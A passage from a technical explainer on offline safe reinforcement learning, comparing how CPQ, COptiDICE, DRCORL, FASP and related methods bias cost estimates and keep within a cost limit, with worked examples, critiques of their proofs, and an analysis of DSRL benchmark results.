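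The argument assumes a density constraint (matching how often each action occurs) rather than a support constraint (choosing only among recorded actions). The table compares the two for actions A and B as the share of A, the safer action, varies in the data. The KL column gives the smallest limit on KL divergence that still permits a policy with a cost of 3. The last column assumes that BCQ-Lag's VAE is exact and that the policy picks A whenever it is among the ten candidates.

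| Share of A in data | Behaviour policy's cost | Smallest workable KL limit | Lowest cost, support constraint | Lowest cost, ten candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 0.20 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 3.97 | 0.91 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 0% | 4 | none | 4 | 4 |

When 80% of the actions in the data are A, the behaviour policy already meets the cost limit, so neither constraint conflicts with it. As A becomes rarer, a density constraint must be loosened further to allow a safe policy. A support constraint conflicts with the cost limit only when A is absent from the data. In that case, no policy supported by the data meets the limit, and the data contain no evidence about a safer action.

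BCQ-Lag falls between the two. When A makes up 1% of the data, BCQ-Lag's ten candidates include A too rarely for the policy to meet the limit, however high the multiplier goes. It would need 41 candidates. This fits the failures that Yao and colleagues found on "tempting" data, which had few safe runs.

This explanation fits the experiments of Xu and colleagues less well. Half of their data came from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one, so BCQ-Lag would have a safe action among ten candidates 99.9% of the time. They still reported zigzag learning curves, which they attribute to much the same conflict. The swing between tied actions is a likelier cause, and *SaFormer* (2023) also traces BCQ-Lag's oscillation to its changing multiplier.

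The conflict is more plausible for BEAR-Lag. Xu and colleagues saw its two multipliers rise alternately, each in response to violations of its own constraint, until reward hardly influenced the policy. BEAR's MMD limit is meant to act as a support constraint, but it can exclude a policy that avoids one of several separate clusters of recorded actions. If half the recorded actions are safe, half are unsafe, and the kernel treats the two groups as completely dissimilar, a policy that takes only the safe ones has an MMD of about 0.71, which is 14 times BEAR's limit of 0.05. A wider kernel, which treats distant actions as partly similar, would lower the MMD.

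Staying close to the data cannot explain every violation of the cost limit. OmniSafe's *Offline Algorithms*, a benchmark page for a safe-learning library, compares BCQ-Lag with plain behaviour cloning at a cost limit of 25. On one task, using the dataset with the most safe runs, cloning had an average cost of 41 and BCQ-Lag had 85. Matching the data more closely would have made BCQ-Lag safer there, so its extra cost must have come from pursuing reward with a Lagrange multiplier that was too low.

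## How can cost estimates be kept on the cautious side?

A Lagrange multiplier responds to estimated cost, so it cannot make up for an estimate that is too low. To be cautious, several methods therefore deliberately bias the cost critic upward, whereas CQL biases the reward critic downward. In the three-action example, the critics estimate a reward of 12 and a cost of 0 for the untried action C, although the true values are 2 and 9. CQL's penalty lowers the reward estimate, but the same penalty on the cost critic would push the cost estimate below zero and make C look even safer.

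### Why the size of a cost estimate matters

Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, point out another difference between reward and cost critics. A reward critic can be quite wrong and still be useful, as long as it ranks the actions correctly. For a cost critic, the size of the output matters too, because the program compares it directly with the limit.

If the reward estimates for A and B are both 3 too high, B still ranks above A and the policy doesn't change. But if the cost estimates are both 3 too low, the true costs of 1 and 4 are estimated as −2 and 1. Every mixture of the two then appears to meet the limit of 3, so the policy always chooses B, whose true cost of 4 exceeds the limit.

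Reward estimates also need slightly more than the right ranking once a policy has to divide its permitted cost between states. Choosing B instead of A gains 3 points of reward for 3 points of cost. If an action in another state gains 10 for the same cost, the policy should take that one first, and the program has to compare the sizes of the gains to find it. An equal error in every reward estimate still does no harm, because it leaves the gains unchanged.

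Taking the lower of two critics' estimates is a common safeguard against overestimating reward, but it would tend to make cost estimates too low. Xu and colleagues therefore use it only for reward and train a single cost critic. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) also warn about this underestimation of cost in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*.

### How CPQ excludes unfamiliar actions

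Constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ), developed by Xu and colleagues, treats out-of-distribution actions as if they exceeded the cost limit. It does this in three steps.

To detect unfamiliar actions, CPQ first trains a VAE on the recorded actions. BCQ uses its VAE to generate actions, but CPQ uses only the encoder, to test the actions that its policy proposes. The encoder maps a state and an action to a normal distribution over possible codes, and CPQ measures the KL divergence between this distribution and a standard normal distribution. For a code of one number, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is $\tfrac12(m^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma=0.8$, it is about 0.17 for $m=0.5$ and about 4.5 for $m=3$. CPQ marks an action as out of distribution if the divergence reaches a chosen threshold.

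This test is not foolproof. The encoder trains only on recorded actions, so nothing forces it to give an unrecorded action an unusual code.

**Raise their cost.** At each recorded state, CPQ draws several actions from the current policy and collects the ones that fail the test. If $\nu$ is the distribution of these actions, the cost critic minimises

$$\mathbb E_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q_c(s,a)-[c+\gamma Q_c(s',a')]\big)^2\Big]-\alpha\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big].$$

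The second term raises the estimated cost of the marked actions. If no action fails the test, only the ordinary squared error remains. CPQ can tune the weight $\alpha$ automatically, raising it while the average estimated cost of the marked actions is below 1.5 times the limit. Because this target applies to the average, a marked action can still have an estimate below the limit if others are high enough.

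**Remove their reward.** The reward critic's target counts a next action only if its estimated cost is within the limit $d$:

$$y=r+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\mathbf 1\{Q_c(s',a')\le d\}\,Q_r(s',a')\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The actor uses the same rule and maximises $\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[\mathbf 1\{Q_c(s,a)\le d\}\,Q_r(s,a)]$. An action over the limit therefore gets a value of 0, whether its cost is truly high or CPQ has raised the estimate. Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative, which makes 0 the lowest possible value. If rewards could be negative, an excluded action with a value of 0 would score higher than a safe action with a value of −5.

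CPQ has no Lagrange multiplier on the policy's cost, so it avoids the swings that one can cause. In early experiments, Xu and colleagues trained the actor on $Q_r-\lambda Q_c$ with the altered cost critic, but this did not work well. A neural network spreads the raised costs to familiar actions near the edge of the data, and a multiplier would penalize the policy for every such increase. CPQ's indicator ignores an increase unless it pushes the estimate over the limit.

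### What CPQ does in the three-action example

If the VAE test detects C, automatic tuning at a cost limit of 3 would raise C's estimated cost from 0 to about 4.5. B's cost of 4 is also over the limit. The actor then compares a value of 5 for A with 0 for both B and C, so it always chooses A.

This prevents the worst mistake, choosing C every time. But CPQ earns a reward of only 5, less than the behaviour policy's 5.6 and the 7 available from a mixture of A and B that meets the limit on expected cost. The target for the earlier action that leads to this state is $0.9\times5=4.5$, compared with $0.9\times7=6.3$ for the best mixture.

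CPQ gives up this reward because it applies the limit to every action in every state, whereas a CMDP limits only the average total cost of a run. For example, a state with an unavoidable future cost of 20 adds only 2 to the expected total if one run in ten reaches it, but CPQ would still treat everything that follows that state as worthless.

If every action in a state is over the limit, they all have a value of 0, so training doesn't favor an action with a cost of 4 over one with a cost of 400. The feasibility method of Zheng and colleagues handles such states better because it switches to reducing the violation.

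CPQ also adds no safety margin for familiar actions, because its extra caution applies only to actions that the VAE marks as unfamiliar. If the cost critic estimates B's cost at 2.4 instead of 4, B passes the test with its full reward of 8, and the policy always chooses it.

### What CPQ's theorems prove

In a table of values, the penalty adds $\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\nu(a\mid s)/\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$ to an action's cost in each round. Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues gives the result after all rounds:

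$$\hat Q_c^{\pi}=Q_c^{\pi}+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,(I-\gamma P^{\pi})^{-1}\Big[\frac{\nu}{\hat\pi_\beta}\Big].$$

$P^\pi$ is the matrix of probabilities that one state-action pair leads to another under the policy, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse adds up the discounted increases along the policy's future path. The theorem gives the size of $\alpha$ needed to raise the cost estimate of every out-of-distribution action above the limit.

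The theorem assumes that every action in $\nu$ lies within the support of the data. It therefore covers rare actions but not absent ones such as C, for which the formula divides by zero. CQL's theory has the same limitation.

The proof also wrongly describes $I-\gamma P^\pi$ as a matrix with no negative entries. Its inverse has no negative entries, but $I-\gamma P^\pi$ can. If one state-action pair always leads to another and the discount factor is 0.9, the corresponding entry is −0.9. Multiplying both sides of a true inequality by a matrix with negative entries can make the inequality false.

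The conclusion still follows from a simpler argument. The inverse equals $I+\gamma P^\pi+\gamma^2(P^\pi)^2+\cdots$, and no term is negative, so the total increase is at least the increase from a single round. Xu and colleagues define an action as out of distribution if $\hat\pi_\beta/\nu\le\epsilon$, so one round adds at least $\alpha/(2\epsilon)$ to the estimated cost of such an action. Since true costs are never negative, $\alpha\ge2\epsilon d$ is enough to bring that estimate to at least the limit $d$. With a limit of 30 and $\epsilon=0.1$, a weight of 6 is enough.

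Theorem 2 contains two claims about the result of long training. The first is that the cost critic's estimate of the policy's cost, $\hat V_c$, is at most the limit, provided that every state has at least one action within the limit. The true cost can still exceed the limit if the critic underestimates the cost of a familiar action, as it did with B above.

The second claim is about reward:

$$\big|V_r^*-\hat V_r\big|\le\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^3}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}}+\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{g(\epsilon)}}\right)\sqrt\delta.$$

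Here $V_r^*$ is the value of the best safe policy, $\delta$ bounds the errors in the Bellman backups, and $g(\epsilon)$ is the frequency in the data of the rarest state that the policy reaches. At a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is at least about $400{,}000\sqrt\delta$, so guaranteeing an error of at most 10 would require $\delta$ to be below one in a billion.

With exact critics, $\delta$ is zero, so the two values should be equal. But in the example, CPQ earns 5 with exact critics, while the best policy within the expected-cost limit earns 7. The "best safe policy" in the theorem must therefore be the best policy that never chooses an over-limit action.

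### CPQ's original experiments

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The cost at each step was the torque the robot applied to its joints, because high torque wears out motors. The limit on total discounted cost was 30.

Each dataset held two million transitions. Half came from a safe policy with low reward, trained online to stay within the limit, and half came from an unsafe policy trained only for reward. Each method was trained for 500,000 steps and tested on ten episodes every 5,000 steps.

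CPQ earned more reward than BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag while meeting the cost limit. It also did well when the limit changed, without any new data. A policy cloned from the safe policy's records can't adapt this way, because those records reflect the original limit.

CPQ's cost was sometimes well below the limit, which suggests that it gave up some reward unnecessarily. Xu and colleagues attribute this to false alarms, in which the VAE test marks a familiar action as out of distribution and CPQ then raises that action's estimated cost. In the three-action example, a false alarm on A would leave all three actions with a value of 0. Even without false alarms, CPQ's rule can leave part of the permitted cost unused, as it does when it chooses A at a cost of 1.

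These datasets suit CPQ because half of the records show safe behaviour. With little safe data, more of the recorded actions would exceed the limit, leaving the policy fewer to choose from.

### Reversing the sign of CQL's penalty

CPQ tests whether an action falls outside the data before raising its estimated cost. Xu and colleagues reject the simpler remedy of reversing CQL's penalty for the cost critic, because when the policy proposes actions well within the data, the reversed penalty would raise their estimated cost too.

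In the example, the best mixture chooses B two-thirds of the time and has a true cost of 3. With the reversed penalty at a weight of 1, the estimated costs are 0.42 for A and 6.33 for B, which average 4.36 under this mixture. The policy would appear to exceed the limit, although both actions are in the data.

But the damage is limited, because the penalty shrinks as the policy chooses B less often and moves closer to the behaviour policy. The estimated cost equals 3 when the policy chooses B about 49% of the time, which gives a reward of 6.47 and a true cost of 2.47. In this example, a reversed penalty with a Lagrange multiplier would do better than CPQ, which earns a reward of 5.

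Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, had already used the reversed penalty in online learning. They wanted a robot to have fewer serious failures, such as falls, while it was still learning. Cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and a failure ends the episode, so the expected total cost is the probability of failure. Their cost critic minimises

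$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}[Q_c(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q_c(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q_c(s,a)-y_c\big)^2\Big],$$

where $y_c$ is the usual Bellman target for cost. The program uses this critic in two ways. During training, a Lagrange multiplier keeps the policy's estimated failure probability below a limit $\chi$, and a separate constraint keeps each new policy close to the previous one.

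While the robot is acting, the program also screens each action. It draws up to 100 actions from the policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, among those at or below the threshold

$$(1-\gamma)\,(\chi-\hat V_C),$$

where $\hat V_C$ is the failure rate in the previous round. If no action passes, it takes the least risky one it has drawn. With a permitted failure rate of 10%, a previous rate of 4% and a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is 0.0006. If the previous rate was above 10%, the threshold is negative and no action with a non-negative risk estimate can pass.

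CPQ, by contrast, uses its cost critic only during training. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* checks actions at the time of use, using a safety estimate to certify the actions that a separately trained policy proposes.

With the two-sided penalty, CQL guarantees only that cost estimates are cautious on average over the policy's actions, but the screening test checks each action separately. In the calculation above, A's estimated cost was 0.42, less than half of its true cost. The problem is probably smaller online, because much of the data comes from recent versions of the same policy, which keeps the penalty small.

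Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the failure probability of each new policy. With high probability, it is at most

$$\chi+\zeta+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The sampling error $\zeta$ shrinks with more data, $\Delta$ is how much the critic overestimates risk, and $\delta$ limits how far the policy can move in one update. The factor $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in risk, over all states, from following the new policy for one step. More overestimation lowers the bound. At a discount factor of 0.99 and $\delta=0.01$, however, the term with $\epsilon_C$ is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. Unless overestimation offsets this term, any $\epsilon_C$ above about 0.0007 puts the bound above 1, where it doesn't constrain a probability.

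In five simulated tasks, including navigation, walking and handling objects, the method had up to 50% fewer serious failures than earlier methods for safe exploration, with competitive task performance. These results don't carry over directly to offline learning, because a robot learning online adds its failures to its data, which can correct a cost estimate that was too low.

*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) tested the reversed penalty on a double integrator, a point whose acceleration the program controls, for which the true safety of each state is known. The critic with this penalty overestimated cost, as intended. The overestimation seemed to vary with how steeply the true safety value changed from one state to the next.

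### COptiDICE and the worst plausible dataset

COptiDICE, a method from Lee and colleagues, estimates cost without a cost critic. It weights each record by the ratio $w=d^\pi/d^{\mathcal D}$, where $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the share of its time that a policy spends on a state-action pair and $d^{\mathcal D}(s,a)$ is the pair's share of the data. In the three-action example, the best mixture gives A a weight of $0.33/0.8=0.42$ and B a weight of $0.67/0.2=3.33$. The weighted average cost of the records is then 3, the policy's true cost.

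COptiDICE solves

$$\max_{d^\pi}\;\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[r(s,a)]-\alpha\,D_f(d^\pi\,\|\,d^{\mathcal D})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[c(s,a)]\le\hat c.$$

The term $D_f$ measures the distance from the data, and $\hat c$ limits the average cost per step rather than the total. Another condition requires $d^\pi$ to be consistent with the environment's transitions between states. A formula gives the best weights for any given Lagrange multiplier, so the whole problem becomes a single minimisation. BCQ-Lag, by comparison, has to train critics, a policy and a multiplier that all depend on one another.

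With exact data, COptiDICE can find the mixture that CPQ misses. It reaches the reward of 7 for any $\alpha$ up to about 1 when it uses the distance measure that Lee and colleagues chose for small problems. It never chooses C, because the data contain no records of C to weight.

With limited data, the weighted average can still be too low, so Lee and colleagues replace it with an upper bound. They consider every dataset that could result from slightly changing the frequencies of the records, within a KL divergence of $\epsilon$, and take the policy's highest cost across them. The altered frequencies must also be consistent with the movement between states. They then use this upper bound to adjust the multiplier.

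In a simplified case without the consistency condition, one recorded run in ten has a cost of 10 and the rest have a cost of 0, so the average cost is 1. At $\epsilon=0.01$, the costly runs can make up as much as 14.5% of the altered dataset, which gives an upper bound of 1.45 on the average cost. At $\epsilon=0.1$, their share can reach about 26%, and the bound rises to about 2.6.

Changing the frequencies protects against having too few samples of a known harm, but it can't introduce a harm that no record contains. If all the recorded runs have a cost of zero, the upper bound is also zero.

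The idea comes from CoinDICE, an earlier method for estimating a policy's value. CoinDICE's bound has a proven confidence level for large datasets, given a suitable $\epsilon$ that shrinks as the dataset grows. The proof does not directly apply to COptiDICE, which saves computation by keeping the weights fixed instead of recalculating them for each altered dataset, as CoinDICE does.

After finding the weights, COptiDICE trains a policy by cloning the recorded actions in proportion to them.

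Lee and colleagues first tested COptiDICE on 10,000 randomly generated problems, each with 50 states and four actions. One action in every state had no cost, so a safe policy always existed. The cost limit was 0.1, and the datasets contained between 10 and 2,000 runs. They compared COptiDICE with three alternatives: a version without the upper bound, a constrained version of SPIBB, and a program that treats the frequencies in the data as the true probabilities.

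When the behaviour policy had a cost of 0.09, just within the limit, the program that treated the frequencies as accurate far exceeded the limit on small datasets. The other two alternatives did better because they stayed closer to the data, but COptiDICE kept to the limit much more strictly. When the behaviour policy had a cost of 0.11, only COptiDICE generally met the limit, and on the smallest datasets doing so reduced its reward somewhat.

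Lee and colleagues also tested the methods on simulated robots, using datasets in which 80% of the runs were safe. Cloning was generally safe but earned little reward. COptiDICE without the upper bound often exceeded the limit, while the full method was more reliable and earned much more than cloning. When they reduced the share of safe runs to 50% and 20% for a walking robot, costs rose for every method, but COptiDICE still avoided violations better than the others. Lee and colleagues did not compare COptiDICE with BCQ-Lag or CPQ, which Xu and colleagues developed at about the same time.

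### Using disagreement between cost critics

Guo and colleagues instead train several cost critics and add a margin where the critics disagree. Their method, DRCORL, uses the estimate

$$Q_c^{\mathrm{UCB}}(s,a)=\bar Q_c(s,a)+k\cdot\mathrm{Std}_i\big[Q_c^{(i)}(s,a)\big],$$

where $\bar Q_c$ is the average of the critics and Std is their standard deviation. They use four critics and $k=2$. If the critics put C's cost at 1, 1, 5 and 5, the average is 3, exactly at the limit. The standard deviation is 2, so the cautious estimate is 7.

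The margin disappears if the critics all give the same estimate, so four critics that put C's cost at 0 give a cautious estimate of 0. This can happen because they all learn from the same records, which contain nothing about C. DRCORL therefore has two further safeguards. Each critic's training objective includes a term that raises its cost estimates for the policy's own actions, like CQL's one-sided penalty with the sign reversed. A diffusion model also learns the recorded behaviour, and a KL penalty discourages the policy from departing from that behaviour.

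DRCORL then chooses what to improve from the cautious cost estimate, divided by the limit:

- Below 0.8, it improves reward.
- Above 1.2, it reduces cost.
- In between, it combines the two updates. If they conflict, it first removes from each the part that works against the other.

The gap between 0.8 and 1.2 shrinks to zero during training. DRCORL multiplies its discounted cost estimate by $(1-\gamma)L$, where $L$ is the episode length, to compare it with a limit on total cost. Like other such conversions, this can miss harm late in an episode.

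Guo and colleagues also bound how far the new policy's cost can exceed the behaviour policy's. If the KL divergence between the two policies is at most $\epsilon_{\mathrm{dist}}$ in both directions, the excess is at most

$$\frac{(c_{\max}+\gamma\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{adv}})\sqrt{2\epsilon_{\mathrm{dist}}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The largest cost of one step is $c_{\max}$, and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}$ measures how much following the behaviour policy for one step can raise the cost. The paper describes the bound as a guarantee that the new policy is at least as safe as the old one, but the bound allows the cost to increase. With a largest step cost of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}=0$, the bound is below the highest possible discounted cost, 100, only if the KL divergence is below 0.00005. The behaviour policy may also be unsafe itself.

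In tests on four simulated robots with a speed-related cost limited to 10, DRCORL met the limit every time. Its normalised costs ranged from 0 to 0.89, and its rewards from 0.68 to 0.88 on the benchmark's scale. It had the highest reward of any safe policy on three robots, but on the fourth, Walker2d, BCQ-Lag had a higher reward (0.80 against 0.74) and a lower cost (0.07 against 0.30). The ablation tests varied the cost limit and the strength of the KL penalty but not $k$, so they don't show how much the margin contributed.

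### Caution in both critics

*VOCE* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addresses how hard it is to earn a high reward while handling both a cost limit and out-of-distribution actions. It uses pessimistic estimates for both critics, low for reward and high for cost, to reduce extrapolation error. The paper reports competitive overall results and better safety than earlier methods.

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* later reported less favourable results for VOCE. In tests on nine robot tasks, VOCE met the limit on five but had an average reward of only 0.13. On four of those five, its reward was 0.05 or less. The paper suggests that data from several different behaviour policies made VOCE alternate between too much caution and too little.

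The method in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, called FASP, also makes both critics cautious. It extends this caution to familiar actions that lead to harm several steps later. It gives each recorded state-action pair a feasibility score, based on the worst discounted cost over the next $H$ steps:

$$F(s,a)=\mathbb E\Big[\max_{0\le t<H}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big].$$

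FASP marks a pair as unsafe if this score is above 0.5. The discount factor is 0.95, so if a violation has a cost of 1, a pair 13 steps before it has a score of $0.95^{13}=0.51$ and is marked as unsafe. A pair 14 steps before the violation has a score of 0.49 and counts as safe.

The score depends on what happened in the recorded runs, so a high value does not mean that harm was unavoidable. If a recorded driver crashed ten steps later, a better driver might still have braked in time. PROCO's estimate, by contrast, assumes that the policy avoids a violation whenever possible.

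FASP uses the scores as follows:

1. Train a VAE to generate state-action pairs for a given score and remaining cost, and train a classifier to recognise unsafe pairs.
2. Generate pairs and keep those that the classifier marks as unsafe.
3. Generate further pairs from scores and costs outside the range in the data. Keep those that the VAE reconstructs badly, as examples of out-of-distribution pairs.
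4. Train the cost critic so that its average estimate for all these pairs is above a chosen level, and the reward critic so that its average estimate is below another.
5. Train the actor with a Lagrange multiplier on cost.

Unlike CPQ, FASP can lower the reward estimate below zero. An unsafe action may earn good rewards for several steps before the violation, so giving zero value to everything after the violation may not rank that action below a safe one. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the violation comes after 14 steps. According to the paper's formula, each step after the violation must then count as a reward below about −0.15. FASP's proof about the cost critic repeats CPQ's mistake of describing $I-\gamma P^\pi$ as having no negative entries.

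FASP stayed within the cost limit on all nine tasks, with an average reward of 0.72 and an average normalised cost of 0.08. Cloning only the safe runs gave an average reward of 0.56 and exceeded the limit on two tasks. On driving tasks, FASP stayed within the limit even when trained on a quarter of the data, while cloning the safe runs did not.

The results depend strongly on the score's time horizon. The table shows the reward for different thresholds, with the normalised cost in brackets.

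| Steps ahead | 1 | 6 | 14 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score threshold | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Car, circle | 1.03 (2.40) | 1.00 (0.89) | 0.67 (0.02) | 0.62 (0.00) |
| Point, goal | 0.97 (4.50) | 0.83 (1.13) | 0.86 (0.46) | 0.31 (0.13) |
| Ant, velocity | 1.21 (2.66) | 0.89 (1.22) | 0.83 (0.07) | 0.41 (0.00) |

Looking one step ahead led to violations on all three tasks, and looking 24 steps ahead reduced the point and ant robots' reward by more than half. The car did best with six steps, but the other two still exceeded the limit at that setting. A designer without a simulator would have to choose the threshold without results like these. The experiments also don't test the two critics' penalties separately, so it is unclear whether both are necessary.

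Results for the older methods vary between papers. On the HalfCheetah velocity task, Guo and colleagues report a cost of 14.7 times the limit for CPQ, while *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* reports 0.71 times the limit. On the Hopper velocity task, Guo and colleagues report the lower figure, 0 compared with 15.3.

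## How well do these methods keep to the cost limit?

BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag, CPQ and COptiDICE often exceed the cost limit, and when BEAR-Lag and CPQ stay within it, they usually earn very little reward. On DSRL, the standard benchmark, BCQ-Lag met the limit on 8 of 38 tasks and CPQ on 20. BC-Safe, which imitates only the recorded runs that met the limit, met it on 31. These results probably overstate how well the methods would do with only recorded data, because the researchers tuned them by running trained policies in the simulator.

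### The DSRL benchmark

Liu and colleagues built DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning) from tasks in three simulators:

- Safety-Gymnasium has 21 tasks. In 16 of them, a simple robot or a car reaches goals, presses buttons, pushes a box or drives in circles while avoiding hazards. In the other five, a walking, hopping or swimming robot must keep below a speed limit.
- Bullet-Safety-Gym has eight shorter tasks, in which a ball, car, drone or four-legged robot runs along a corridor or moves in a circle.
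- MetaDrive has nine driving tasks, which combine three levels of road difficulty with three levels of traffic. Collisions, leaving the road and speeding all add to the cost.

Liu and colleagues collected the data by training several online safe-learning algorithms while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit. For the driving tasks, they varied how aggressively a standard driver model behaved. They then removed some of the runs that had nearly the same total reward and cost, leaving about 75,000 runs. The datasets therefore cover the range from careful to reckless behaviour. Records from a hospital or a factory, where everyone tries to follow the same rules, are probably less varied.

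Liu and colleagues trained each method at three cost limits, with three random seeds per limit, and tested every final policy on 20 episodes, so each published figure is an average over 180 episodes. The limits were 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two simulators. Normalised cost is the total cost divided by the limit. Normalised reward is 0 for the lowest total reward recorded on a task and 1 for the highest, so a policy that does worse than every recorded run scores below 0.

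### Results on the 38 tasks

The table shows the average normalised reward and cost for each simulator, followed by the number of tasks where the average cost was within the limit. The last column counts only the tasks where the method also earned a reward above 0.1.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (reward / cost) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (reward / cost) | MetaDrive (reward / cost) | Tasks within limit | Also reward above 0.1 |
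|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all runs | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 | 7 | 7 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 | 26 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 | 8 | 8 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 14 | 5 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 | 20 | 6 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 | 8 | 8 |

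BCQ-Lag was hardly safer than behavior cloning on all runs, safe and unsafe. It earned more reward, but its average costs were about the same. Behavior cloning exceeded the limit on 31 tasks, and BCQ-Lag, with its cost critic and multiplier, met the limit on only two of those, Walker2d's speed task and one driving task.

CPQ met the limit on more tasks, but on 14 of the 20 its reward was 0.04 or less. These include all nine driving tasks, where its reward was lower than that of any recorded run. On the four button-pressing tasks, it had the highest reward of any method, but its costs were 3.2 to 12.5 times the limit. BEAR-Lag also met the limit on every driving task but had almost no reward. On the four-legged robot's speed task, CPQ and BEAR-Lag both had no cost and a reward of −1.01, far below any reward in the data.

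BC-Safe was the most reliable of these methods at keeping to the limit, but it earned lower rewards. Although it trained only on runs that met the limit, it still exceeded it on seven tasks, and on two of those its cost was more than three times the limit. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), a sequence model that does not learn a Q-function, met the limit on 21 tasks and usually earned more reward than BC-Safe.

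### Are biased cost estimates to blame?

Liu and colleagues attribute the methods being sometimes reckless and sometimes too cautious to errors in estimated cost. COptiDICE also fits this explanation, because it too estimates its policy's cost from the records. However, Liu and colleagues inferred this from the pattern of results and did not compare the critics' estimates with measured costs.

They also suspect that long tasks are harder. The circle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym are almost identical, but an episode lasts 500 steps in the first and mostly 200 or 300 in the second. CPQ met the limit on one of the four circle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium and three of the four in Bullet-Safety-Gym. BCQ-Lag exceeded the limit on all eight, so shorter episodes alone did not make it safe.

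Three further tests changed the data:

- **Less data.** Most methods had higher costs when trained on fewer runs. BCQ-Lag and CPQ were especially sensitive to the amount of data, while CDT coped well with little.
- **Missing good examples.** Liu and colleagues removed the more rewarding half of the low-cost runs, which left high rewards mainly in costly runs. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, this usually led to policies with high reward and high cost. Removing the more rewarding half of the high-cost runs instead tended to make the policies safer.
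- **False records.** They relabelled 1%, 5% or 10% of the high-cost runs as having low cost and high reward, as might happen with a faulty sensor or a lucky escape. Several methods got much worse. In Safety-Gymnasium, CPQ lost a lot of reward while its cost rose.

These tests reflect real conditions better than the main results do, because a company's records are rarely as large, varied and accurate as the full DSRL datasets.

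### A second comparison, at a limit of 10

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared their method, QPT, with eight others on the same 38 tasks. They used a single cost limit of 10, which is at least as strict as DSRL's lowest. Every older method met the limit on more tasks than in DSRL, although one would expect fewer policies to meet a stricter limit.

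| Method | Tasks within limit, DSRL | Tasks within limit, Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 31 | 37 |
| BCQ-Lag | 8 | 15 |
| CPQ | 20 | 27 |
| COptiDICE | 8 | 14 |

The most likely explanation is how each study chose which results to report. For each method, Hu and colleagues reported the configuration with the highest reward among those whose cost in testing was below the limit, or the one with the lowest cost if none was below it. DSRL instead tuned its settings beforehand and reported the final policy of every run.

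Choosing results this way makes methods look safer than they are. Suppose a method's true cost is 1.1 times the limit, and its measured cost varies with a standard deviation of 0.15 times the limit. One configuration has about a 25% chance of appearing safe, and the chance that at least one of ten such configurations appears safe is about 95%. QPT met the limit on all 38 tasks, but on 13 of them its measured cost was between 0.90 and 0.99 times the limit, where a small error could hide a violation. The main table doesn't report the spread between runs.

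Some of the figures for older methods also appear to come from DSRL, although Hu and colleagues say they ran these methods themselves. On the four button-pressing tasks, every reward and cost for BCQ-Lag, CPQ and COptiDICE matches DSRL to the last digit. So do BC-Safe's figures on the harder car-circle task. DSRL's costs are averages over limits of 20, 40 and 80, so they are not comparable with costs at a limit of 10. A policy with the same total cost at every limit would have a normalised cost about 3.4 times as high at a limit of 10 as in DSRL's average. BCQ-Lag also has identical figures on two circle tasks, 0.53 for reward and 8.35 for cost, which suggests another copying error.

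Most of the other figures differ from those in DSRL, and the driving results differ sharply. COptiDICE's average driving reward fell from 0.58 to 0.07, and its cost fell from 2.77 to 0.93. BCQ-Lag's driving cost fell from 2.05 to 0.64. The change in limit alone is unlikely to explain such large drops, because both methods would have had to produce policies that were several times safer.

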